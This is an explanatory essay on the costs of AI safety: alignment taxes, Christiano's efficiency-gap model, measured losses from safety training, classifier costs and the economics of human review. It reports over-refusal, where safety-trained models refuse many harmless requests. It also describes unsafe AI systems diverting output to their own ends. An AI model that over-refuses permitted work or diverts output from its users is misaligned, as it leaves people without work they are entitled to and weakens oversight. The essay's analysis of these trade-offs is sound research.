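# What AI Safety Costs and Who Will Keep Paying for It

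## The basic trade-off and its terms

Making an AI system safe, or making sure people can check and stop it, lowers its performance and takes money, labour and time that its developer could have spent getting more work out of it. For example, two insurance companies might buy the same AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, such as reading files, writing to customers and making payments, while a chatbot only answers questions. One company lets the agent settle claims alone, and the other has an employee approve each step. The second company pays an extra salary, and its customers wait while the employee reads. But if the agent misreads a policy or tries to pay a fraudster, the second company has a fair chance of catching the mistake before the money leaves.

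The rival's safety cost is everything it gives up: the salary, the delay, the claims it never gets to, and any customers who leave for the quicker company. In return it gets human control, which means people can in practice check, correct or stop what the AI does, and keep the benefits of its work. The first company is close to pure optimisation, because it picks whatever settles the most claims per dollar and has no safety or control requirement to meet. The efficiency gap is how much more a safe system costs than the cheapest system that does the same task. Here, it is the difference between what the two companies spend to settle an identical claim.

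### Two meanings of "alignment tax"

Researchers often call the cost an "alignment tax", where alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. The essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with the idea, and Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, with popularising the term. Authors have since used it in both a narrow and a wide sense, and much of the disagreement about whether the tax is large comes from confusing the two.

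Technical papers mostly use "alignment tax" in the narrow sense, which covers only what a model loses in performance. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general set of tests before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 70 to 67 has a tax of three points. Even the narrow sense is not fully settled. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) also count a loss of calibration, which is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A plain accuracy score doesn't measure this. Young (2026) writes in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* that the tax is widely discussed but that nobody had formally characterised it.

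In the wide sense, the alignment tax is the whole safety cost. The wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety researchers, defines it as the extra cost of an aligned system relative to an unaligned one, including developer time, computing power and lost performance. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split this total into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, in circulation by January 2023. His performance tax is the narrow sense of the term. He adds a development tax (researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate a model's answers) and a time-to-deployment tax, the calendar time between having a trained model and having one safe enough to release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* makes nearly the same division and rates one proposed method, training advanced AIs to have human values, as very good on performance,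 fairly good on cost and poor on date. A single figure for the tax can hide such differences. It is clearer to use "alignment tax" for lost performance and "safety cost" for the total.

Leike also converts lost performance into an efficiency gap by asking how much extra computing power the safer model needs, each time it is used, to match the unsafe model's score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing power, which he calls a 100% tax. Based on computing power alone, it costs twice as much to run as the unsafe model.

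### Why a requirement lowers the score and may still be worth having

Suppose the claims company can run its agent in three ways, with the following invented figures for a day's work. "Earnings" is what the company maximises. "Harm to others" is what wrongly refused customers and fraud victims lose, which does not appear in the company's accounts.

| How the agent runs | Earnings | Harm to others | Real value |
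|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $1,000 | $300 | $700 |
| A person approves large or unusual claims | $900 | $50 | $850 |
| A person approves every step | $400 | $10 | $390 |

A company free to choose runs the agent alone and earns $1,000. If a person must approve large or unusual claims, the company can no longer do that, and the best it can earn is $900. No requirement could raise its best result above $1,000, because a requirement only removes options. The best result falls if the requirement removes the best option, and otherwise stays the same. In mathematical terms, the maximum of a function over part of a set cannot exceed its maximum over the whole set.

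The last column shows that the same requirement that cost the company $100 raised real value from $700 to $850, because the company had been maximising a figure that left out the harm. But a safeguard can also lower real value. Requiring approval of every step leaves $390, well below the $700 the agent produced with no supervision. The table can therefore support either someone who wants a particular safeguard or someone who thinks it is too expensive, and their disagreement is about the sizes of the numbers.

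Measures that leave out harm are common, in part because harm is hard to specify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) traces one group of AI accidents, including side effects, to a wrong objective function, the formula that defines success for a system. In that case the developer may want to prevent the harm but has failed to include it in the formula. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit) describes a different case, in which a system does exactly what its operator wants but harms other people. Engineering the system to follow its operator's wishes more closely will not prevent this harm.

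One objection to all this comes from experience. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post of September 2024, argues that the significant tax alignment researchers had long predicted looks increasingly unlikely. It cites a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom rejected the idea that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, though this is evidence of researchers' opinions rather than a measurement of cost. Leike also allows for negative taxes, and reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, to models of similar size without that training. How can safety training improve a score if adding requirements never does?

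The table assumes a company that already knows its best option. Real developers have to search for theirs, and work done for the sake of safety sometimes turns up a method that makes the product better at everything. Once the method is known, a developer with no interest in safety can copy it too. Any remaining safety requirement then has to be compared with the improved product, and against that baseline its cost is zero or more, as before. A negative tax is therefore good news for the first developer to find it, but only weak evidence that the remaining safeguards will be free. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that studies of the tax have measured several distinct things, and sensibly recommends that researchers test safety and usefulness together without assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

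### Christiano's model of the efficiency gap

In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano proposed a rough way to think about how large a safety cost a society can bear. The essay is preserved on Arbital, which was an online encyclopedia project. It is undated, but it belongs with the writings on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, whose index page he last edited in February 2016. It probably dates from about then or earlier, years before anyone sold agents like the one in the example.

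Christiano describes a system by two numbers, efficiency and safety. Efficiency compares its cost with that of the cheapest system that can do the same task, so a system costing twice the minimum is 50% efficient. Safety is the share of the system's output that the user can expect to keep, with the rest going to whatever other ends the system is pursuing. Output is proportional to efficiency, so the user ends up with efficiency multiplied by safety. If an unsafe agent is fully efficient but diverts a fifth of what it produces, its user keeps 80%. A safe agent at 90% efficiency leaves its user with 90%, so even a selfish user prefers it. If the safe agent is only 40% efficient, the selfish user switches to the unsafe one, giving up some control in exchange for more output. Christiano adds that some people will choose unsafe systems for other reasons. They may share the system's goals, or trade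 with someone who does and who subsidises its use.

Christiano points out that as AI gets cheaper relative to labour, the penalty for involving people grows, until an efficient system must need almost no human work. If an AI agent costs $5 per claim and a human approver costs another $5, supervision doubles the cost. If the agent's cost then falls to 50 cents and the approver's stays at $5, a supervised claim costs eleven times as much as an unsupervised one.

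Resources put into the more productive unsafe systems compound faster than the rest, and the share of the world's resources that people control shrinks. Christiano estimated that a tenfold productivity advantage, in the world as it was when he wrote, would mean a 30- to 1,000-fold gain in relative influence per decade. The range depends on whether one compares the tenfold advantage with average economic growth or with the return on other investments.

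He does not show the working, but it can be reconstructed. If the economy grows at 3.8% a year and unsafe investment grows ten times as fast, at 38%, continuous compounding multiplies the ratio between them by e^3.42, or about 30, in ten years. With a 7.7% return on capital instead, the multiple is e^6.93, or about 1,000. At that upper figure, unsafe systems that began with a thousandth of the world's resources would hold roughly half of them a decade later. If safe systems are 90% efficient, the same calculation gives the unsafe side a relative gain of only 4 to 9% per decade, which leaves a lot of time to respond.

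That difference in time helps explain Christiano's best-known judgement, that there is a good chance society can handle a 10% efficiency gap but it is pretty unlikely to handle a tenfold one. He therefore argues that raising safe systems from 10% to 90% efficiency is worth more than raising them from 1% to 10%, and that the last few points up to 100% matter less. These are one researcher's judgements, and he offers no data for the thresholds. The compounding calculation also assumes that owners keep reinvesting, that returns hold up as unsafe investment grows, and that no government steps in. He warns against conclusions that lean heavily on the model, since many unsafe systems may not fit it. The model treats an unsafe system as diverting a share of output, which is a poor description of an agent that empties the company's bank account in one afternoon.

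The tolerable gap also varies by setting. Christiano thought a project with a secure lead might be able to run at a tenth of its possible efficiency if AI went from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks, though he considered that scenario unlikely. Leike also accepts a larger gap for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't compete for customers. If this work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before any tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

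For a company selling to the public, however, Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers who use a model through an API can switch suppliers very easily. This is mostly compatible with Christiano's 10%, because the two were asking different questions. Christiano was asking whether a whole society, with its laws and professional norms, could stop people from taking a 10% advantage, while Leike was asking whether one firm could turn the advantage down alone when its competitors took it. If both are right, whether a firm can bear a modest safety tax depends on the rules around it.

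### Reducing the cost or finding the will to pay it

Christiano distinguishes two responses to the tax, which are to reduce it and to pay it. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, traces them to a talk he gave in April 2020. Reducing the tax is largely technical work. Researchers can advance the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align, or find ways to make other kinds easier to align, until the tax is so small that developers choose the safe version anyway. In the best case, which the Alignment Forum wiki calls "No Tax", nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system. In the worst case, "Max Tax", aligning a system makes it useless, so the choice is between an unsafe AI and none. The wiki's editors expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

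Between those extremes, someone has to persuade individual companies and governments to accept the extra cost, or arrange for groups of them to accept it together. In the Arbital essay, Christiano thought informal cooperation could cover a small efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, because engineers prefer to work on projects they believe are good for people, which puts unsafe projects at a slight disadvantage. For a moderate gap, action by the most efficient jurisdictions might be enough. If unsafe systems were many times more efficient, he would be surprised to see international agreement strong enough to block them, and he compared the task to nuclear disarmament.

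The trade-off becomes political because the insurance company that pays for an approver bears the whole salary, while much of the benefit goes to customers and strangers. Krueger (2023) argues along the same lines in *Sociotechnical AI safety* that safety is not purely a technical problem, because keeping a human in the loop becomes very expensive and because safety is a common good, so developers lack a proper incentive to invest enough in it. An appeal to conscience may persuade one company to pay for safety, but getting all of them to pay takes a rule or a subsidy. Either one needs supporters with enough power to put it in place and keep it there against those it costs money. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) similarly states, in its section on technical methods, that effective approaches will need the resources and political will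 to put technical solutions into practice.

Technical progress reduces the burden that has to be met through politics and may allow more time, but it probably does not remove the need for political action. In *Handling destructive technology*, Christiano (2016) conceded that even if researchers solved the problem of controlling AI, they would only be "delaying the inevitable" as far as the need for global coordination goes. He still thought the work was well worth doing.

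## What safety costs in a model's performance and running expense

How much of the burden of AI safety people have to meet through politics depends on its total size. Researchers have measured two parts of it fairly directly: the skill a model loses during safety training, and the extra computing power that safeguards use on each customer request. By 2026 they had found ways to reduce both, although most of the evidence on lost skill comes from small models that anyone can download.

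### How safety training disturbs other skills

A language model computes its replies using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Many parameters serve several purposes, so the ones that help a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb may also help it solve equations. During training, the model is repeatedly shown examples, and its parameters are adjusted slightly each time to reduce its error on them. If all the examples are refusals, the adjustments are chosen only to improve refusals and may make the model worse at solving equations.

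Whether a shift in the model's parameters harms a skill depends on the shift's direction. The gradient for a skill is the direction that raises the model's error on that skill fastest. A small step of safety training that points partly along the gradient for maths makes the model worse at maths. A step that points partly against it makes the model better, and a step at right angles leaves maths roughly unchanged. The maths error changes by approximately g · d, the inner product of the maths gradient g and the step d.

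*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats this loss as a case of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. The paper doesn't claim that forgetting explains the whole loss. Poor training data, badly calibrated refusals and the choice of benchmark (a standard test for models) can also contribute.

The usual measure of performance lost to safety training, the score before it minus the score after, varies a lot with the test. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, went through two rounds of training on safety examples. Its score on StrongREJECT, a test of refusing harmful requests, rose from 56.6 to 99.9. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, fell by about two points, from 71.1 to 69.0. But on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions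 such as a word limit, it fell by 24 points, from 67.3 to 43.3. A developer who ran only MMLU would have concluded that the training barely reduced performance. Meta had already given the model some safety training, so these figures measure the effect of adding more.

### Young's frontier

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, turned this picture of directions into a formula. A model's representations are the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. Young assumes that moving them in one fixed direction makes the model safer, and moving them in another makes it better at some skill. Safety training moves the representations, and developers limit how far they move so that the model stays close to the original.

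Let B be the largest permitted move, a the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction, and C the capability change, meaning how far the move goes in the capability direction. Now split the move into C and a second part, P, at right angles to it. Because the safety direction lies at angle a from the capability direction, each unit of C adds cos(a) to safety and each unit of P adds sin(a):

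safety gain = C cos(a) + P sin(a)

By Pythagoras, C² + P² cannot exceed B², so P can be at most sqrt(B² − C²). Substituting that value gives the frontier, the greatest safety gain available for each capability change:

safety gain = C cos(a) + sin(a) sqrt(B² − C²)

Suppose B = 1 and the angle is 120°, so that the two directions partly oppose each other. If the developer allows no change in capability (C = 0), the safety gain is sin(120°), or 0.87. The maximum gain of 1 requires moving straight along the safety direction, which gives C = cos(120°) = −0.5. The developer can therefore gain the first 0.87 of safety without losing capability, but gaining the last 0.13 lowers capability by 0.5. The loss grows steeply near the maximum, where raising the safety gain from 0.99 to 1 lowers capability by about 0.13.

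When the safety and capability directions are 60° apart, moving straight along the safety direction raises safety by 1 and capability by 0.5. The developer can still gain 0.87 of safety while keeping capability unchanged.

| Angle between directions | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the greatest safety gain | Young's "tax rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.87 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
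| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.87 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 180° | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The tax rate in the last column cannot show whether safety and capability agree or conflict. For a single skill, Young defines the rate as the square of cos(a), which removes the minus sign, so it is 0.25 at both 60° and 120°. At 0°, the formula reduces to safety gain = C, so each unit of capability brings a unit of safety. Yet Young describes 0° as a linear and unavoidable trade-off, in which any safety gain requires giving up almost as much capability. That description fits 180°, where safety gain = −C.

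The frontier is sound, and one of Young's corollaries correctly shows that capability gains can improve safety when the two directions agree. The mistake matters because Young hopes developers will measure the tax rate for each skill before training to predict which skills will get worse. A high rate would mean only that safety training is likely to change a skill a lot. To predict whether the skill will get better or worse, a developer also needs the sign of the cosine.

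Young also predicts how the overlap changes as models grow. A small model has to pack many features into few dimensions, so unrelated features share dimensions. This accidental overlap should shrink in larger models, provided the number of skills grows more slowly than the number of dimensions. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require a good sense of what the reader believes, so a bigger model won't separate them. Young suggests measuring the overlap across models of different sizes to distinguish the two kinds, but doesn't run the experiment.

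The theory covers only small changes and average inputs, and it assumes the right safety direction is already known. Young expects safety against deliberate attackers to involve a larger trade-off than the formula predicts.

### What reasoning models lose, and how much of it researchers can save

Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at maths and science. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards made it safer but lowered its accuracy on three benchmarks. They compared two sets of safety training examples: DirectRefusal, which consists of short refusals, and SafeChain, whose examples reason at length about whether a request is safe. DirectRefusal restored more safety than SafeChain but also lowered accuracy more.

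Safety training can sharply reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on the DirectRefusal safety dataset. The share of safe responses rose from 38.3% to 99.5%, but average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.8% to 18.5%. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems fell from 81.4% to 10.2%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science with four options per question, the trained model scored 25.8%, about the same as guessing.

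Xie and colleagues suspected that the loss in accuracy depended on who had written the training examples. Other models or people usually write them in a style unlike the target model's own, and imitating them pulls the model away from the way it normally reasons. The researchers therefore had the model rephrase each example in its own words before training on it. Average accuracy was then 48.7%, which recovered about three quarters of the loss but left a gap of nine points, and 96.3% of responses were safe.

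Their other experiments mostly support the explanation, though the numbers are noisy. Accuracy fell as they added more of the original examples and rose as they replaced originals with rephrased ones. But accuracy was 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in the other for what looks like the same set of 600 original examples, so differences of a few points don't mean much. When they trained a small add-on to the model instead of all its parameters, accuracy rose to 59.2%, slightly above where it started, which would be a negative tax. In the comparison run, however, the original examples left all but one of the safety scores unchanged, which suggests that the run barely changed the model, so the result needs repeating.

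Another remedy targets the interference directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning problems together and compared the two gradients at each step. If the safety step would make reasoning worse, they subtracted the part responsible. Otherwise they left the step unchanged. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses a blunter rule, which removes everything the safety step has in common with a few reference skills, including any part that would have improved them. In Young's terms, Sun and colleagues' rule changes the safety step when the angle is 120° but not when it is 60°, while the blunter rule changes it in both cases.

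Even the blunter rule left Llama with a score of 57.7 for following instructions instead of 43.3, although its score for refusing harmful requests slipped from 99.9 to 94.5. The rule also lengthened a training run from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes in the study's cost comparison, so preserving some of the model's performance adds to what Leike calls the development tax.

The table gives average scores for the reasoning models. The "standard method" is DirectRefusal in Xie and colleagues' study and STAR-1, another set of safety examples, in Sun and colleagues' study.

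| Model and tests | Before | After a standard method | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B, four tests (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| s1.1-32B, four tests (Xie and colleagues) | 68.4 | 47.0 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, five tests (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5 | 61.5 | 64.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, five tests (Sun and colleagues) | 73.4 | 68.7 | 73.8 |
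| DeepSeek-R1 (671B), MMLU only (Sun and colleagues) | 86.6 | not reported | 85.3 |

Sun and colleagues' 7B model lost four points after training on STAR-1, a set of safety examples. Another model, s1.1-7B, lost 17 points when Xie and colleagues trained it on the same set. The two teams used different models, tests and settings, and it is hard to say which of these made the difference, but clearly no single figure can tell developers how much performance they will lose by training on a given set of safety examples.

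Sun and colleagues write that their method effectively eliminates the tax. This is nearly true of the average scores, but some individual scores fell. The 7B model's score on a coding benchmark dropped from 39.8 to 33.7, and the 14B model lost three points on MMLU while its average rose by half a point. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on that test raises the average by about 0.7 points.

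*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of performance that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that a slight loss remained even after earlier attempts to reduce it. A loss in average scores no longer looks inevitable, though a loss in particular skills may still be.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier in training. They built models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. Given scenarios with one safe and one unsafe action, the model trained with these documents chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, against 45% for the model trained without them. Average scores across seven benchmarks fell by at most four points. The paper calls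 this minimal, which seems fair for such a large change in behaviour, although a company that advertises its benchmark scores might disagree.

Almost all these models are small and open. The exception in size is DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from early 2025. It lost 1.3 points on MMLU while its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%. This is encouraging, but Sun and colleagues give no maths or coding scores for it, and by late 2026 the best models were far more capable.

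Outsiders can't do the same subtraction for a closed model such as Claude, because Anthropic sells only the safety-trained version. Anthropic could do it, since it has used versions of Claude without that training as a baseline in its own tests. Larger models may well lose less performance. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, ordinary safety training lowered scores by 39 points in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 21 points in one with 32 billion. But that compares only two models, and one of the four tests was different for each.

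### Refusing harmless requests

After safety training, a model may refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal. Customers notice it quickly, but reasoning benchmarks don't measure it.

Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless prompt in XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse safe requests. After training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, it answered only about half of them, Xie and colleagues report. A third training set, which includes harmless requests and explains why the model should answer them, kept the figure at 81%. Teaching a model to refuse takes little training, and most of the work goes into teaching it when not to. In the same study, ten examples were enough to make the model respond safely to roughly nine in ten harmful prompts, but it then answered between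 30% and 52% of the harmless ones.

Sun and colleagues had the same difficulty. Across three tests, their 7B model refused 4.7% of harmless prompts before safety training and 47.7% after it. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%, but also lowered the safety score from 99.0 to 96.1. The reasoning average of 64.8 in the table is for the version trained without those examples. It is almost the same as the original model's, but it doesn't measure the roughly tenfold rise in refusals of harmless prompts. Sun and colleagues' main results include no reasoning average for the version that refused less. The three tests use prompts chosen because they look dangerous, so refusal rates in ordinary use should be much lower.

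### The running cost of safety filters

A developer can also add a filter, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs. The filter doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't make the model less capable, but it uses computing power on every request and sometimes blocks a harmless one.

Anthropic has published cost figures for filters that block help with weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a product. A later version, limited to chemical weapons, used two smaller models to check requests and replies. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with this version cost 23.7% more in computing than running it without filters. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals.

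Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the 2026 version adds about 1% more computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Most of the saving comes from a probe, which needs very little computing because it checks numbers the model has already computed while writing its reply. Only the 5.5% or so of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious goes on to a separate filter that needs more computing. Anthropic reports that the new system also stops more attacks, so the saving doesn't seem to come from weaker protection.

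These percentages have different baselines. The 23.7% is a share of the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the 1% is an estimate for traffic on Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares both generations of filter on the same scale, where the older filters cost 100 and the new system costs 3.5. Applying that ratio to the original 23.7% gives 0.8%, which is close to Anthropic's 1%. This is only a rough check, because the older filters in the comparison are not quite the ones from 2025. The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction is relative to an intermediate design that cost 150 on the same scale. Relative to the older filters, the reduction is about 29-fold.

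The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure is the increase in refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and the second is the share of all queries that the new system flagged during a month of traffic on a later model. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the older filters refused 0.073% of traffic, which would make the drop about a third. Either way, the new system flagged only about one query in 2,000.

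In Christiano's terms, a safeguard that adds 23.7% to running costs makes a system about 81% efficient, and one that adds 1% makes it 99% efficient. The efficiency gap from Anthropic's filters has therefore fallen from above the 10% he thought society could probably handle to well below it. But the filters cover only one group of hazards, and protecting against fraud or cyberattacks as well would add the cost of those safeguards. The figures also come from Anthropic itself, and although a major machine-learning conference accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, outsiders cannot rerun the measurements on the company's private traffic.

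### Whether reliability makes the cost zero or negative

Some people argue that safety costs a developer nothing, or even makes it money, because customers want models they can rely on. If so, a model should do customers' work at least as well after safety training as before. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT fits this prediction, and the small gains in average scores above just about fit it too.

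*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family. It concludes that reasoning gives a model a significant advantage in safety. But a ranking of finished models can't show how each would have scored without safety training, and OpenAI may have put more safety work into GPT-OSS than other developers put into their models. Huang and colleagues tracked individual models through training and found that learning to reason made them less safe.

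"Reliable" is also a loose term in this argument. An insurance company wants its claims agent to follow instructions, get facts right and not pay fraudsters. Training that prevents deception or other misconduct could help, and Tice and colleagues' method is a step toward that. Most of the other training described here teaches a model to refuse, and the insurer gains little from an agent that won't process a claim because the customer mentioned poison. In the Llama experiment, safety training made the model worse at following instructions, which is a large part of what customers mean by reliability. Anthropic acknowledges that unnecessary refusals frustrate users.

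Even when the tax is negative, a developer who maximizes safety can forgo some capability. On Young's frontier, maximizing safety at 60° raises capability by 0.5, but using the same permitted change to maximize capability would raise it by 1, so the developer forgoes 0.5. At 120°, the developer forgoes 1.5, three times the measured tax.

Sun and colleagues, who report the best results for reasoning models, trained on maths and coding problems alongside the safety examples. Their main results compare the finished models with the originals, so the 14B model's half-point gain might have come entirely from the extra maths and coding. To find out, they would have to compare that model with one given the same maths and coding training but no safety training.

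The argument that safety costs almost nothing is much stronger for the filters. A filter that adds 1% to computing costs needs to bring in or keep only a little business to pay for itself, while one that adds 23.7% needs a great deal. How much customers will pay for either depends partly on what competitors offer.

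## What it costs to keep people checking the work

Anthropic's safety filters became much cheaper once its engineers found ways to run them with less computing. But human review, in which people check an AI system's output or actions before or after they take effect, mostly uses people's time, and people don't read faster when a model improves. Christiano expected the penalty for involving people to grow as AI got cheaper, and it also grows as AI gets faster.

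### How the penalty grows

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 10 are human review, and AI speeds up only the other 90.

| Speed of the other work | Hours with review | Hours without review | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 90 | 1.1 |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 0.9 | 12.1 |

If AI does the other work s times faster, the ratio is 1 + s/9. It keeps rising as the AI gets faster because the reviewed project can never take less than 10 hours. In the last row of the table, the reviewed project is 8% as efficient as the unreviewed one, a wider gap than the tenfold one Christiano doubted society could handle.

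Review takes the same 10 hours in every row, and a company that reviews everything still finishes a project about nine times faster than it did without AI. But the fastest AI could have completed another 11 unreviewed projects in those 10 hours. That lost output will matter to a company that sells projects by the thousand, though it may not matter to a hospital that needs one project done well.

Hiring more reviewers shortens the wait without reducing the labour. If ten people can each check a tenth of the project at the same time, the project takes 1.9 hours from start to finish, but the company still pays for 10 hours of review.

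### A model of automation and verification

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of a whole economy around this imbalance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They give every task two costs. In the simplest version of the model, the cost to automate a task is

c_A = i / K

where i is the task's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, and K combines the computing power and knowledge available to the AI. The cost to verify the result is

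c_H = w × t / S

where w is an expert's wage, t is the time it takes for a mistake to show up, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A mistake in a computer program may show up in milliseconds, but a bad venture capital investment can take years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. Experienced people also charge more, however. If an expert has twice the experience but earns three times the wage, verification costs 50% more.

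A company automates a task when the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to verify the result when the cost of verification, c_H, is below its checking budget, B. Catalini and colleagues call the tasks that meet both conditions the "Safe Industrial Zone", and those that are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". People continue to do the tasks that are too expensive to automate.

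More computing power raises K, which makes more tasks cheap to automate, but K doesn't appear in the formula for verification. Suppose AI can cheaply do the easier half of all tasks, and companies can afford to check 40% of tasks, spread evenly across all levels of difficulty. AI then does 20% of all tasks with affordable checking and 30% without. If K doubles, AI can cheaply do every task, 40% with affordable checking and 60% without.

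A company may profit from leaving AI work unchecked even when checking would save money for society as a whole. In an invented example, a check costs $10 per task and catches every failure. Without it, one task in 100 fails, which costs the company $200 and other people $2,000. Skipping the check saves the company $10 per task and loses it only $2 on average, so the company is better off not checking. But the average loss to everyone, including the company, is $22 per task, which is more than the check costs. If a court made the company pay more than $800 of the $2,000, the company would also do better by checking. Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality, because the work looks fine until the damage appears.

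Catalini and colleagues also expect reviewers to become scarcer. In their model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it, and that experience fades over time. If AI halves the time people spend on the work and no practice replaces it, their experience eventually halves too, and the cost of verification doubles if wages stay the same. An insurance clerk who never handles ordinary claims won't learn to spot an odd one, and may also lose bargaining power. The paper cites evidence that young workers have lost jobs in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with the model, but it doesn't measure anyone's ability to check an AI's work. Catalini and colleagues also accept that practice on simulated cases could replace some of the lost experience.

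### Whether the checking has to stay human

Much of the pessimism comes from Catalini and colleagues' assumption, in the basic version of their model, that computing power reduces the cost of doing the work but not the cost of verifying it. If AI made review ten times faster as well, the 100-hour project would take 10 hours with review and 9 without, and the penalty would stay at 11%. Catalini and colleagues agree that better monitoring tools can reveal mistakes sooner. So the gap widens only if those tools improve more slowly than the AI does, and the model doesn't show whether they will.

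Catalini and colleagues count a check as part of doing the work once it becomes a measurement that a machine can carry out, such as an automated test of a program. Verification, as they define it, is therefore done only by people, and the practical question is how much of it will remain. AI can also check other AI's work, and this should get cheaper as the work itself does, but systems with similar training may miss the same errors. Catalini and colleagues assume that the penalty for such shared errors is large, but they don't estimate it.

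The model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, though the paper notes that expert wages could rise and that liability or insurance could raise the budgets. The verification formula counts the expert's wage for the whole time before a mistake shows up, because the expert remains responsible throughout. That probably overstates the cost for someone like a venture capitalist, who can wait for the results of many investments at once.

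One reason to involve people is accuracy, but an insurer that cared only about correct payments could reasonably use an AI checker alone if it made fewer mistakes than any employee. Another reason is that people will struggle to correct or stop a system that none of them understands. This is a good argument for keeping some informed people with authority over the agent, but a much weaker one for having them read every claim.

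### What experiments on people and AI measure

If people improve on an AI's work, the better results offset part of the cost of review. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, each measuring the difference in performance between two ways of doing a task. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). But in experiments that also tested the AI alone, which provided 171 of the effect sizes, people working with AI did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35).

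Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, with a small correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine results measured as exam marks, completion times or error rates. If people alone average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means that people with AI average 75.3. In a separate example with the same standard deviation, if the AI alone averages 80, a g of −0.35 means that people with AI average 76.5, so an employer who cared only about the average score would use the AI alone.

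The negative result has held up fairly well. The same researchers' 2024 analysis found −0.23, along with a gain of 0.64 over people alone. That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI and almost entirely different studies. Removing outlying experiments from the new data shrinks the shortfall to −0.20.

The average still rests on only 54 experiments, and it is a poor guide to any particular job because over 90% of the variation in the results reflects real differences between studies. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because the better performer was chosen after the scores were known and may have been partly lucky. The gain over people alone may be overstated, since smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when journals prefer to publish successes.

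AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second AI system, from a different developer, found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers.

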